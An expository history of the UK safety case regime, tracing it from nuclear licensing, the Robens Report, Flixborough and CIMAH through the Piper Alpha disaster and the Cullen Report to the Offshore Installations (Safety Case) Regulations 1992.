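# Origins of the UK safety case regime: nuclear licensing, Flixborough, Piper Alpha and the Cullen Report

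## Rules, goals and the first safety cases before 1988

A safety case is a document in which the operator of a hazardous installation shows that it has identified the major hazards there and controls them adequately. British law requires one for nuclear sites and for offshore oil and gas installations, and a similar document, the safety report, for large chemical works. The offshore requirement, which is the best known, came into force in November 1992, four years after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. It followed the recommendations of Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry. Most of its ideas were already in use on land, as a result of nuclear licensing, a review of factory law and the response to an explosion at a chemical plant.

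### Rules and goals

*The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) compares the legal responses to earlier disasters to explain how safety law had changed. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, which was also the only source of air, and 204 miners suffocated. New legislation then required every seam in a mine to have at least two shafts or outlets. More than a century later, an explosion at Flixborough in England and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy led to the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH), which required manufacturers using certain dangerous substances to demonstrate to the regulator in writing that they had identified the major hazards and provided adequate controls.

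The first law required the same precaution at every mine in the country, while the second required each company to work out what could go wrong at its own plant and choose its own precautions. Cullen explains the difference by saying that major accidents usually result from several factors coinciding, so they are unlikely to recur in exactly the same way. A second shaft provides a way out of any mine whose first shaft is blocked, but a rule against the particular fault at Flixborough would have prevented few other accidents.

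Prescriptive regulation spells out the particular safety measures to be taken. Goal-based (or goal-setting) regulation states the safety objective and leaves the choice of measures to the duty holder, the operator or owner on whom the law places responsibility. Peter Wilkinson, an offshore safety official in Australia, gives an example of each in *Safety Cases* (2002). Under prescriptive British regulations of 1965, nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 set a goal, requiring secure fencing for "every dangerous part" of machinery without specifying which parts or what sort of fence. That wording dated from the early 1900s, so goal-based law was not a modern idea. Many people credited the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts that anyone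 researched the reasons closely and suspects that active inspectors had much to do with it.

Cullen also drew a distinction that the usual labels hide: every legal requirement is prescriptive, but some prescribe a process and others an outcome. The first kind requires the employer to take certain steps to find hazards, assess risks and select precautions, while the second specifies the precautions themselves. A duty to write a safety case is therefore quite prescriptive about process but leaves the outcome largely open. Cullen did not think either style should replace the other. Specific rules make it clear what the law requires, and inspectors can more easily detect and prosecute a breach. But such rules also go out of date, cannot cover every contingency, and may weaken the duty holder's own sense of responsibility.

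### Nuclear licences

The strictest form of control makes an activity unlawful until the state permits it. Britain adopted this for civil nuclear power after a fire at the Windscale reactor site in 1957. The Nuclear Installations Act 1959 followed, and McFadden credits it with making possible a specialist regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. Parliament consolidated the legislation in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Under section 1 of that Act, in its 2014 wording, nobody may use a site to install or operate a reactor without a nuclear site licence, except for reactors that are part of a ship or other means of transport.

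The early regime did not cover Windscale itself or the other sites of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran the country's nuclear research. In Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the chief inspector recalls that the inspectorate spent most of the 1960s on the construction and operation of the Magnox stations, Britain's first generation of commercial reactors.

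The power in these Acts to attach conditions to a licence does not show that any licence of the 1960s required a safety case. Wilkinson comes close to dating the safety case from the Acts when he cites the 1965 Act together with a standard licence condition that requires an adequate safety case, but he describes the condition in force in 2002. A 1972 official review of safety law described ministers using licences to control the design, construction and operation of nuclear plants, and its short account of the system did not mention a written case.

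The term "safety case" appears in *Licensing of PWR's in the United Kingdom*, an undated appendix on pressurised water reactors. It describes how the electricity utility prepares "the safety case" for a power station, and how the inspectorate reviews it in detail and advises on changes before issuing the licences. The nuclear industry was therefore using both the phrase and the practice by the time the appendix was written, but the appendix does not show when the phrase first appeared or when licences first made the document compulsory. Today's standard licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and arrangements for reviewing it periodically, according to the guide *Safety cases* from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the inspectorate's successor.

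The principle of permission before operation can safely be traced to 1959. Cullen thought it justified only where the hazard, or the perceived hazard, is so great that no other approach would be adequate. The licensing body needs extensive expertise, and its main threat, revoking the licence, is powerful but blunt.

### The Robens Report and the 1974 Act

Outside the nuclear industry, the law on safety at work had developed piecemeal in response to accidents. In May 1970 Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review all of it. The Robens Committee (1972) began its list of defects in *Safety and Health at Work* with "there is too much law". Nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules supplemented nine groups of statutes. In England alone, five government departments, seven inspectorates and the local authorities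 administered them. One set of regulations, from 1921, still governed a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more. About five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered.

The committee also doubted that more rules would help. Fatal accidents in factories had fallen from 17.5 a year per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, but the committee could find no clear trend within the 1960s. In 1966 factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months. They attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of regulations. They thought further regulations would not have prevented most of the rest, which came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. From this the committee drew what it called its most fundamental conclusion: "We need a more effectively self-regulating system." It held that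 those who create risks and those who work with them should carry the primary responsibility for controlling them.

This evidence concerns falls, handling injuries and dropped objects, which limits its relevance to the later history. It is little help in working out how to prevent a rare explosion at a plant where the daily accident record may be excellent.

Some readers also took the report to be blaming the victims, because it named apathy as the most important single reason for accidents at work. Ashton (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, thinks that reading unfair, since the report told employers to look first to their own attitudes. Ashton also quotes the historian Chris Sirrs, who found from the background papers that the committee leaned heavily on the views of the Department of Employment and quickly dismissed the trade unions' case for more inspectors and higher fines. Even so, unions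 and employers jointly pressed the government to legislate.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 put the main proposals into law. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees, including through safe systems of work, training and supervision as well as safe machinery. Section 3 protects others whom the business may put at risk, including the public. The Act also created the Health and Safety Commission to make policy and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to enforce the law. Almond and Esbester (2016), in *Il/legitimate risks?*, stress that employers, unions and local government all had seats on the Commission, which formalised an older practice of governing safety by consultation. HSE's remit came to include farms, factories and nuclear power stations. Removing the old law took much longer. Cullen notes that 28 Acts and 367 sets of regulations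 were still in force in May 1994.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

The duties in sections 2 and 3 apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament had left this qualification out of some older statutes. Cullen cites a 1949 case in which the House of Lords dealt with a duty to keep a hoist "properly maintained". The owner was in breach because the hoist failed, even though nobody could have anticipated the failure or could explain it afterwards.

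In the same year, Lord Justice Asquith gave the qualified duty its lasting interpretation in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. In his view, "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. If the owner can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, the owner need not take the measure. The owner must still take it if the sacrifice is only somewhat greater than the reduction in risk is worth.

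The burden of proof falls on the duty holder. In *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons* (1967) the House of Lords held that once an injured worker had proved that a workplace was not safe, the employer had to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable to make it so. The courts apply the same approach to prosecutions under the 1974 Act, so an accused company, unusually, has to establish its own defence. Cullen gives the later example of the Science Museum in London, where the prosecution needed to show only that the bacterium behind legionnaires' disease might escape from the museum's cooling tower. The museum then had to argue about what was practicable.

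Regulators usually shorten this to ALARP, for risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), ONR treats ALARP and the statutory phrase as the same test, but advises using the statute's wording in legal proceedings.

Asquith's last point was that the owner must do the weighing before the accident. The 1974 Act did not require anyone to write it out in full and send it to an inspector. A safety case comes close to this, because it commits the duty holder to an account of its risks and precautions in advance, when the regulator can still challenge it.

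### Flixborough and the Advisory Committee

The Robens Committee warned in 1972 that some British sites held such large quantities of explosive or flammable substances that any failure of control could cause disaster. It was wary of licensing in general, because too much of it might encourage the idea that the licensing authority, rather than whoever created the risk, was responsible for controlling it. But it made an exception for high-hazard installations, such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals.

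Two years later the chemical plant at Flixborough blew up. A badly designed modification to the plant failed and released several tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid held at high pressure and temperature. The vapour formed a cloud, ignited and exploded. The explosion killed 28 people on the site. Wilkinson counts 36 injured there and another 53 casualties outside, but *Major Hazards*, a paper by the HSE policy official Williams, places the 36 off the site. It also records damage to 1,821 houses, shops and factories.

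The official Court of Inquiry devoted an appendix of its report, *The Flixborough Disaster*, to evidence on how a 20-inch pipe and its bellows, the flexible joints, had ruptured. It referred wider questions, including the siting of plants, emergency arrangements and the licensing of storage, to a special committee or other bodies. The Health and Safety Commission had by then set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, as a minister told the Commons on 2 May 1975 (Hansard, 1975). Licensing was a real option. The government told the Commons on 12 May that the 1974 Act already allowed regulations to license premises, processes or individuals (Hansard, 1975).

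The committee's first report, in 1976, proposed a three-part strategy of identification, prevention and control, and mitigation. Operators would first tell the authorities if they had a major hazard, which the committee defined by a list of chemicals and threshold quantities. They would then assess their processes, work out the likelihood and consequences of accidents, and use the results to choose precautions. Since some accidents would happen anyway, planners should keep housing away from the sites, and emergency services and neighbours should know in advance what to do.

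By 1978 the Commission had published draft regulations for consultation, and Barrell was already considering how to assess operators' submissions in *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations*. The notification part became law in 1982. A second stage would have required a detailed hazard survey from any site holding at least ten times the notifiable quantity of a substance.

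In its second report, of 1979, the committee named its approach "supervised self-regulation". As Cullen summarises it, the committee argued that strongly interventionist licensing tends to transfer responsibility away from the operator and that it discourages innovation. It wanted regulations to make management work out its own solution under the regulator's supervision. The committee was applying Robens's worry about licensing to the kind of site for which Robens would have allowed an exception.

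A company that treats a licence as a certificate of safety may well stop looking for problems. But Cullen reports no measurements to support this claim, and present nuclear practice suggests that the effect is not inevitable. ONR's draft principles leave prime responsibility with the licensee, who cannot delegate it and has to write the safety case as well as hold the licence. The committee's objection is stronger against a licence that consists of the regulator's own detailed conditions than against one that depends on the operator's reasoning.

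### Seveso and CIMAH

The British hazard survey was never introduced in its planned form. In 1976 a runaway reaction at a pesticide plant at Seveso released toxic chemicals, including dioxin, over almost 2,000 hectares, and more than 70,000 animals died. After debates in the European Parliament and the Council, the European Commission (1979) proposed a directive, which the Council adopted in 1982. Williams maintains that British officials, who had already partly developed their own scheme, strongly influenced the directive. He worked for the body he is praising, but the directive clearly resembles the 1976 strategy.

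Britain implemented the Seveso Directive through CIMAH in 1984. Manufacturers within its scope had to prepare a written safety report describing the dangerous substances, the installation, its management system, possible major accidents, and the measures to prevent them and limit their effects. They also had to write an on-site emergency plan, supply information for the county's off-site plan, and make sure people living nearby knew the hazards and what to do. Mansfield (1992) notes that this onshore safety case had to address dangers to the public and the environment as well as the workforce.

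The report caused the most trouble at first. It took a lot of work to write, and HSE had to find the staff to evaluate it. Williams recalls arguments with industry over how much detail to include and whether companies needed quantified risk assessment, which estimates risk in numbers from the frequencies and consequences of possible accidents. Firms also wanted to know whether disclosing a hazard would oblige them to fit new safety devices to old plant. That worry was reasonable, since a duty to look for weaknesses is of little use if firms don't act on what they find. The scheme also had gaps, because negotiators had deliberately set thresholds to save scarce resources. Williams concedes that a site below them could still have an accident with serious effects beyond its fence.

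Regulation 7 of CIMAH required manufacturers to submit a report, but HSE did not formally approve or accept it. Although HSE could demand improvements until the information satisfied it, as Cullen explains, the manufacturer's right to operate did not depend on a favourable decision. Allison (1995), in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*, written when he was head of HSE's offshore division, identifies the lack of formal acceptance as a main difference from the later offshore regime. CIMAH did not apply to offshore installations, so the North Sea had neither system in the 1980s.

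## The Piper Alpha fire and the failure of offshore regulation

### The offshore rulebook

When Britain opened its continental shelf to oil and gas companies in 1964, it had no substantive safety law for offshore work. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) describes how the government copied, almost word for word, the model licence clauses it had issued for onshore drilling in 1935. One clause required the licence holder to obey any instructions the minister gave about safety, health and welfare. Because the ministry lacked expertise, it told companies to follow a code of practice from the Institute of Petroleum, which had no legal force. If a company ignored the code, the only apparent sanction was to revoke its licence, and the ministry had no power over contractors, who were not parties to the licence.

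In September 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem found gas 42 miles off the mouth of the Humber. Burke (2015) dates the North Sea industry from this discovery. The rig was due to move to a new site when it collapsed and sank on 27 December. The accident killed 13 workers and injured five (Occupational Health & Safety, *Sea Gem Disaster Victims Remembered, Highlighting Offshore Safety*, 2015). The official inquiry had no formal powers because no statute covered the rig. It called for a code with statutory authority and "credible sanctions". But it also thought that generalisations "could well be both inapt and dangerous" because the industry was so large and the evidence so complex. Paterson points out that a detailed statutory code consists of such generalisations.

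Parliament passed the *Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971* in response. The Act left the details to regulations, which ministers could supposedly update quickly as technology changed. Eleven sets of regulations appeared between 1972 and 1980. The earliest covered registration, managers and logbooks. Rules on construction and survey followed in 1974, on operational safety and emergency procedures in 1976, on life-saving appliances in 1977 and on fire-fighting equipment in 1978. Rules on well control, which means preventing the pressure in a well from forcing out oil and gas, came last, in 1980. By then the big Forties, Brent and Piper fields had been producing for at least four years. The regulator later admitted that it had produced the 1976 safety rules "hurriedly" and after "inadequate consultations".

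### Two regimes under one department

In 1977 the government extended the general duties of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 offshore, but none of the regulations made under it. It also kept the 1971 rulebook, which the Act could have replaced. Goal-based duties and prescriptive rules therefore both applied offshore, while CIMAH, introduced later, applied only onshore. The Petroleum Engineering Division of the Department of Energy enforced both sets of law, acting as HSE's agent for the 1974 Act. The same department issued the licences to explore and produce. The division had few people to enforce the law. According to Hansard (1976), 13 of the petroleum engineering staff held inspectors' powers in 1976, and ten of those worked in London.

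After a blowout on the Norwegian platform Ekofisk Bravo in 1977, the British government appointed a committee on offshore safety under J. H. Burgoyne, a consultant and visiting professor of industrial safety. In the Burgoyne Report, published in 1980, the members agreed that dividing responsibility among three agencies caused delay and overlap, and that a single agency should take the lead. The majority favoured the Department of Energy. The two trade union members, Lyons and Miller, dissented in favour of HSE and warned of the "possibility of shared values and membership of closed groups" between the inspectors and the industry.

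Hansard (1980) records the Commons debate on the report. Hamish Gray, the energy minister, argued that offshore platforms were unlike anything on land and that only his department had the necessary specialists. He thought it dangerous to separate safety from production, because inspectors also needed to understand the oil reservoirs. David Owen, for the opposition, replied that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate had been just as specialised when it moved to HSE, and that the petroleum inspectors could take their knowledge with them. Norway had already moved offshore safety from its energy ministry to its labour ministry at the end of 1978. Owen thought an official who was also supposed to get as much oil ashore as possible would have divided loyalties. The government sided with the majority, and HSE seconded four inspectors to the department in February 1981.

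Owen had the stronger argument about expertise. When the government finally decided in 1990 to transfer offshore safety to HSE, it planned to move the specialists too. It is less certain that the conflict of roles did any harm. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told the Commons that Cullen had found no evidence of the department putting production before safety (Hansard, 1990).

There is better evidence that the arrangement left the inspectors isolated. Burgoyne had recommended that future regulations specify objectives. In a later debate (Hansard, 1991), the opposition spokesman Frank Dobson quoted Cullen's findings that there had been "virtually no progress" on this by 1988, and that the department's policy had distanced offshore regulation from the mainstream of modern practice. Hansard (1981) lists nearly 30 of Burgoyne's recommendations that the government had carried out, at least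 in part, by the end of that year, but the government did not change the basic design of the rulebook.

### The night of 6 July 1988

The Piper Alpha platform stood about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Its operator, Occidental, began producing oil there in December 1976 and added gas treatment plant two years later. Macleod and Richardson (2018) note in *Piper Alpha* that Occidental put the new equipment beside the control room and below the radio room and the accommodation. The plant separated out condensate, a liquid consisting mainly of propane. Two pumps, A and B, injected the condensate into the oil export pipeline.

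On 6 July pump A was out of service for maintenance that had not yet started. Under a separate permit, workers had removed its pressure safety valve, which was one floor above the pump and out of sight of it. They had almost certainly covered the open pipe with a blind flange, a metal plate, but nobody had tested the flange for leaks. They had not finished the job when the day shift ended. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Cullen's findings, the supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators the state of the work. At the shift handover the crews discussed the pump but not the valve.

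At about 21.45 pump B cut out and would not restart. Liquid was building up in the gas plant and would eventually have shut down the whole platform (Marsh, 2023, *Gas Condensate Reinjection Pump Leak*). The operators knew that nobody had started work on pump A, so it was reasonable to try it. They apparently did, and condensate sprayed from the loose flange and exploded at about 22.00.

That last step is an inference, because most of the platform ended up on the sea bed and none of its senior managers survived. Witnesses described the failure of pump B, the gas alarms, a long screech and a flash. From this the inquiry concluded that the most likely cause was a leak of perhaps 30 kg of condensate over thirty seconds, after an attempt to restart pump A. Macleod and Richardson add that the inquiry could conclusively rule out few of the other explanations, but that many of them required several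 unlikely events in a row.

The later events are better established. The explosion broke pipes in the next module and started a large oil fire. Burning oil spilled onto the floor below and heated the gas risers, the pipes that connected the platform to pipelines on the sea bed. At about 22.20 the riser from the Tartan platform burst and released gas at about three tonnes a second. Macleod and Richardson consider Piper Alpha doomed from that moment. A second gas line burst at about 22.50. The blast destroyed a rescue boat, killing two of its three crew and the six men they had just pulled from the water. The line to the Claymore platform burst at about 23.20, when the structure was already starting to collapse.

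There were 226 people on board, most of them off duty in the accommodation block. They had been trained to gather there and wait for evacuation, which everyone expected to be by helicopter. But smoke covered the helideck within about a minute of the first explosion. Nobody organised an attempt to lead the men out. Most survivors climbed down knotted ropes or jumped, some from more than 50 metres up. The main accommodation block eventually slid into the sea with at least 81 men inside.

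The disaster killed 167 people: 165 from the platform and two rescuers. Smoke killed 109 of them, 13 drowned and 11 died of injuries including burns. The cause of four deaths is unknown, and 30 bodies were never recovered. Cullen concluded that significantly fewer men might have died in the accommodation if someone had told them to get out by whatever means they could.

### Whether detailed rules would have helped

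The failures behind the Piper Alpha disaster differed a good deal in how easily a rule could have prevented them, so the disaster does not prove that prescriptive rules do not work.

Occidental had already written detailed rules for its permit-to-work system. Maintenance and operations staff were supposed to inspect the site of a job together before signing off the permit, but maintenance staff often signed it and left it on a desk. Staff in the safety office filed suspended permits by trade, not location, so even an operator who checked the permits for pump A might have missed the one for its valve. Cullen found that people "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the procedure. Pump A's valves had no locks, and a law requiring a physical lock on equipment under maintenance might have prevented the restart, but only if somebody had fitted the lock.

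The problem had even come to light under the existing law. In September 1987 a rigger died on Piper Alpha in an accident that exposed failings in both the permits and the handovers. The authorities prosecuted Occidental under the 1974 Act and the company pleaded guilty, but it made no substantial improvement to the permit system. The better criticism of the law is that the conviction led to no follow-up.

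A simple rule would have been most useful for the fire pumps. They were meant to start automatically, but the crew routinely switched them to manual to avoid sucking in a diver. After the explosion, nobody could get through the smoke and flames to start them. Other platforms switched to manual only when divers were working close to the intakes, and a 1983 audit had recommended that Piper Alpha end its stricter practice. The law could have required pumps to stay on automatic unless divers were near the intakes, and an inspector could have checked the switch.

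Water could not have put out the oil fire, but it might have cooled the gas risers and delayed their rupture. Even that is uncertain, because tests in May 1988 had found that about half of the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit module were blocked, and nobody knows whether the explosion broke the water main.

In 1991 Wakeham argued against detailed rules because safety objectives offshore often conflict. The pumps are an example, since a rule written only to protect divers would have required the setting that disabled the fire-water system.

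The risers are a harder case for opponents of prescription, because Occidental had been free to use its own judgement and had judged badly. SPE's *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the quantity of gas in the three pipelines. Occidental had commissioned a report on riser ruptures, which rated them a more serious hazard than the company had thought, and senior managers responded by questioning the author's qualifications. Managers also knew that the platform's steel, which had no fireproofing, could fail within 10 to 15 minutes in a fire fed by a large stock of pressurised oil or gas. Cullen recalled in a 2018 speech, reported by Energy Voice, that they had rejected both fireproofing and isolation valves on the sea bed as impractical. The government made new rules on emergency shutdown valves while the inquiry was still going on, without waiting for a new philosophy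 of regulation.

The oil that neighbouring platforms kept producing mattered more to the fire than their gas. Tartan started to shut down its oil production only at about 22.40 and Claymore at about 23.00. Until then, their oil flowed backwards through a shutdown valve on Piper Alpha that had apparently not closed tightly, and fed the fire beneath the risers. Their managers could see that something was wrong but expected an instruction if they needed to stop, and the explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications. Dobson told the Commons, and others often say, that the platforms kept pumping gas into the fire. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the gas would almost certainly have made no difference, because so much was already in the pipelines and it could not have been vented in time.

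A rule could have required Tartan and Claymore to stop production whenever a connected platform was on fire and out of contact. But someone would have had to study the platforms as one system to see the need for it, even though Texaco ran Tartan and Occidental ran Piper Alpha and Claymore. Inspecting each platform separately would not have revealed that need.

Stricter enforcement of the rules might even have made the evacuation worse. Occidental was supposed to hold weekly drills but recorded only 13 in one six-month period, and some survivors had never learned where the life rafts were or how to launch them. Enforcement would have helped with that, but it would also have given the men more practice in going to the accommodation to wait for helicopters. Occidental had assumed that no accident would put the helideck out of use almost at once, and drills do not test that assumption. The company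 missed its best opportunity to test it when it added the gas plant, because it did not properly reconsider a design that had treated fire, not explosion, as the worst case.

### What Cullen concluded

The inquiry sat for 180 days, and the government published the report on 12 November 1990. Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* quotes Cullen telling a 2013 conference that he had expected to deal mainly with hardware. He found instead that the management of safety was involved in everything. At paragraph 14.52 of the report, he criticised Occidental for being unprepared for a major emergency and for taking a superficial attitude to the risk of one. Managers assumed the permit system was working because they had heard of no problems, and did not check for themselves.

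Cullen was equally critical of the Department of Energy, whose inspections he called so superficial that they were of little use for judging whether the platform was safe (paragraph 15.48). He also doubted whether inspections of that kind were an effective way to assess safety management (15.50).

These two criticisms call for different remedies. More and better inspectors might address the first. Dobson put the number of full-time field inspectors in 1988 at eight, and later at six, for 217 installations, and quoted Cullen's finding that persistent undermanning had affected the frequency and depth of inspections. Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, which must be a much broader count. He preferred the second criticism, and told the Commons that Cullen "did not question the effectiveness of the inspection in its own terms" but thought it concentrated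 too much on hardware. That is a generous reading of paragraph 15.48, although Wakeham also reported that Cullen thought it unfair to blame the individual inspector, who had done a competent job within the existing system.

Cullen argued that prescriptive regulations encourage companies to aim only for compliance instead of assessing the risks of their own workplace (paragraph 21.51), and that they deal poorly with dangers that arise when several components interact (21.42).

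Piper Alpha is weak evidence for the first claim, because Occidental's staff ignored written procedures and skipped required drills rather than complying too closely. A defender of the old system could reasonably say that nobody had tried enforcing it properly. The second claim fits the disaster much better. A missing valve, a switch set to manual, oil from a neighbouring platform and a helideck above a gas plant might each have seemed tolerable alone. Rules could have dealt with several of these hazards, but seeing how they could combine would have required an analysis of the whole platform and its connections.

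Such an analysis is useful only if the company acts on it. When Wakeham presented the report to the Commons, the Labour MP Marjorie Mowlam pointed out that auditors had already told Occidental not to leave its fire pumps on manual. She asked how anyone could know that the new safety audits would work. Wakeham replied that operators would have to include arrangements for auditing their own management of safety, and that the regulator would have to ensure that they did.

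## What Lord Cullen recommended and how the 1992 Regulations worked

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them immediately. About a third concerned evacuation, escape and rescue, according to Pape (1992) in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*. The central recommendation was that the operator of every offshore installation should write a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. The case would have to show that the operator had an adequate safety management system, meaning the organisation, procedures, monitoring and audits by which it controlled risk. It would also have to show that the installation had a temporary refuge, a protected place where people could survive a fire or explosion until they could evacuate. Cullen also wanted goal-setting regulations in place of detailed ones, and a single regulator for the industry within HSE.

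At paragraph 17.35 of his report, Cullen explained that a safety case was primarily a way for a company "to assure itself that its operations are safe", and secondarily a way to demonstrate this to the regulator. Wendes quotes this passage in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment* and admits that BP, which had 28 installations to assess, found it difficult to keep to that order of priorities. Its engineers were always guessing what the regulator would eventually want.

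Cullen asked for four studies "forthwith", before any new law. They covered the risk of fire, the vulnerability of emergency systems, the entry of smoke and gas into the accommodation, and evacuation. BP had about eight months to complete the evacuation studies for 25 installations. These should logically have followed the fire studies, but there was no time to wait.

### The transfer to HSE

HSE's new Offshore Safety Division took over from the Departments of Energy and Transport at the beginning of April 1991, and the employment secretary became the responsible minister. Barrell, who led the division, reports in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that it had about 100 staff at the start and 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors, and aimed to reach about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise its annual budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years.

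For the first year, HSE enforced offshore law as an agent of the Employment Department. The *Offshore Safety Act 1992*, passed on 6 March, let it do so in its own right. The Act added the safety of offshore workers, installations and pipelines to the purposes of the 1974 Act. It also brought the 1971 rules under the 1974 Act, so that ministers could replace them with new regulations. Breaking those regulations could now carry up to two years in prison.

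One provision allowed the energy secretary to exercise licensing powers "without regard to safety considerations". This completed the separation of roles that David Owen had argued for in 1980. The energy department could concentrate on oil and gas, and nothing it did under a licence could weaken the safety law that HSE enforced. A second Act, passed the same month, protected safety representatives from dismissal or other penalties for doing their job.

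### From submission to acceptance

Ministers made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* on 16 November 1992, and nearly all of them took effect on 31 May 1993. The operator had to prepare the safety case for a fixed platform, and the owner had to prepare it for a mobile installation such as a drilling rig. The Regulations set separate requirements for designing a new platform, for abandoning an old one, and for combined operations, in which one installation works temporarily alongside another.

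The operator of a production platform already running in 1993 had to describe the structure and plant in its safety case, with scale diagrams, and state the maximum number of people on board. It also had to describe its control of wells, any dangerous pipelines, and its arrangements for detecting hazards and protecting people. Regulation 8 required the operator to demonstrate that its safety management system was adequate to ensure compliance with safety law, and that it had adequate arrangements for auditing that system. The operator also had to show that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, had evaluated the risks, and had reduced them, or would reduce them, to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

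The Regulations defined a major accident broadly. The term included any fire, explosion or release of a dangerous substance that killed or seriously injured someone. It also included major structural damage, helicopter collisions and certain diving accidents. Any other work accident counted if it killed or seriously injured at least five people. Pape gives the example of a crane dropping its load onto a group of workers.

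If the operator still had improvements to make, the safety case had to describe them. This made it harder for an operator to shelve a warning the way Occidental had shelved its report on the gas risers. The summary for safety representatives had to include the improvements and their completion date, and HSE's inspectors could later check progress.

The operator of an existing platform had to submit its case by 30 November 1993 and could keep operating while HSE assessed it. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the procedure. Assessors normally discussed their concerns informally before sending the operator a written Issue Note, graded by severity:

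| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator must resolve the issue before HSE can accept the case |
| 2 | The issue may prevent acceptance |
| 3 | HSE is making an enquiry, such as a request for more information |
| 4 | HSE is confirming progress, such as the end of a stage of assessment |

A case manager then made a recommendation, and senior managers in the division decided. They notified the operator and the workforce's representatives. HSE undertook to give the operator a chance to resolve the problem before rejecting a case, and an operator could ask the members of the Executive itself to review a refusal. From 30 November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted case.

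HSE wanted to see the designs of new platforms early enough to influence them, but the details of a design emerge only as a project develops. It complained that some operators had sent in their design cases too late for its comments to make much difference, but conceded that a detailed submission was almost inevitably late.

After HSE accepted a safety case, the operator had to keep it up to date, and HSE had to accept major revisions before they became part of it. Mondaq's *New safety case regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry* adds that a case lasted three years, after which the operator had to resubmit it.

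### The duty to follow one's own case

Regulation 10 made it a crime for an operator to fail to ensure that people followed the health and safety procedures described in its accepted case. The accused had a defence if they could prove that following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's safety in the circumstances, and that there had been no time to revise the case. They also had a defence if they could prove that they had taken all reasonable precautions but someone else had failed in a legal duty to co-operate.

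This addressed a failure the old rulebook had handled badly. Occidental's permit-to-work procedure was a company document, and its staff disregarded it. If an accepted safety case had included the same procedure, an inspector could have compared practice with the text and prosecuted any departure from it, without having to work out what would have been reasonably practicable. The operator would in effect have written its own prescriptive rules. But a company gains nothing legally by promising more than it must, so the duty gives it a reason to describe its procedures vaguely. HSE's power to withhold acceptance was the main check on that.

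### Did acceptance go too far?

During consultation on the offshore rules, some people objected that requiring formal acceptance went further than CIMAH, which only required companies to submit their reports. Barrell replied that they had misunderstood Cullen, whose eighth and ninth recommendations explicitly required acceptance. A CIMAH report only had to give information, while an offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate. He thought it inconsistent for HSE to demand this demonstration and then refuse to decide whether it had succeeded. He also said offshore workers deserved the extra assurance because they were isolated and exceptionally vulnerable if an accident escalated.

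The argument about consistency is convincing, but it does not resolve the older worry that official approval shifts responsibility to the regulator. The Regulations dealt with this through careful wording. HSE accepted a case by telling the operator it was "satisfied with the case for health and safety" made out in it. Pape stresses that HSE was accepting an argument, and that the operator remained just as responsible for the installation as before. Workers did not always understand this, and in HSE's 1995 survey more than a fifth thought HSE was responsible for producing the safety cases.

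### The temporary refuge

Most of the dead on Piper Alpha had been waiting in an accommodation block that could not keep out smoke. A temporary refuge had to last long enough for people to gather, find out what was happening, decide whether to fight the fire or leave, and evacuate. Pape describes the refuge as a system, because a smoke-proof room is useless if people cannot reach it or get from it to the lifeboats. The routes to the room needed to survive for less time than the room did, and the routes to the lifeboats had to be passable only briefly, but perhaps well after the accident began.

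This was the only place where Cullen specifically called for quantified risk assessment (QRA). Pape reports that under HSE's 1992 draft guidance, the refuge had to protect people for at least an hour, and the chance of it failing within its required endurance time should generally be below 1 in 1,000 a year.

That limit was not especially strict. Over 25 years of operation, it allows a platform about a 2.5 per cent chance of losing the refuge. Operators submitted cases for 216 existing installations, and if all of them had only just met the limit, one refuge would have failed about every five years. An operator who met the limit therefore still had to reduce the risk further if that was reasonably practicable. Mansfield foresaw some conflict in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* between a fixed number and a test that depends on cost. An old platform might be unable to meet the number without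 enormous expense.

Industry complained mainly that HSE had applied a lesson from one large platform to small platforms, mobile rigs and installations that usually had nobody on board. Wendes feared that concentrating on the refuge would divert effort from other dangers. Barrell agreed that the right provision depended on the installation but refused to make everything negotiable. An operator could omit all or part of a refuge if it achieved a similar standard of safety by other means, though HSE expected to allow this only in special cases.

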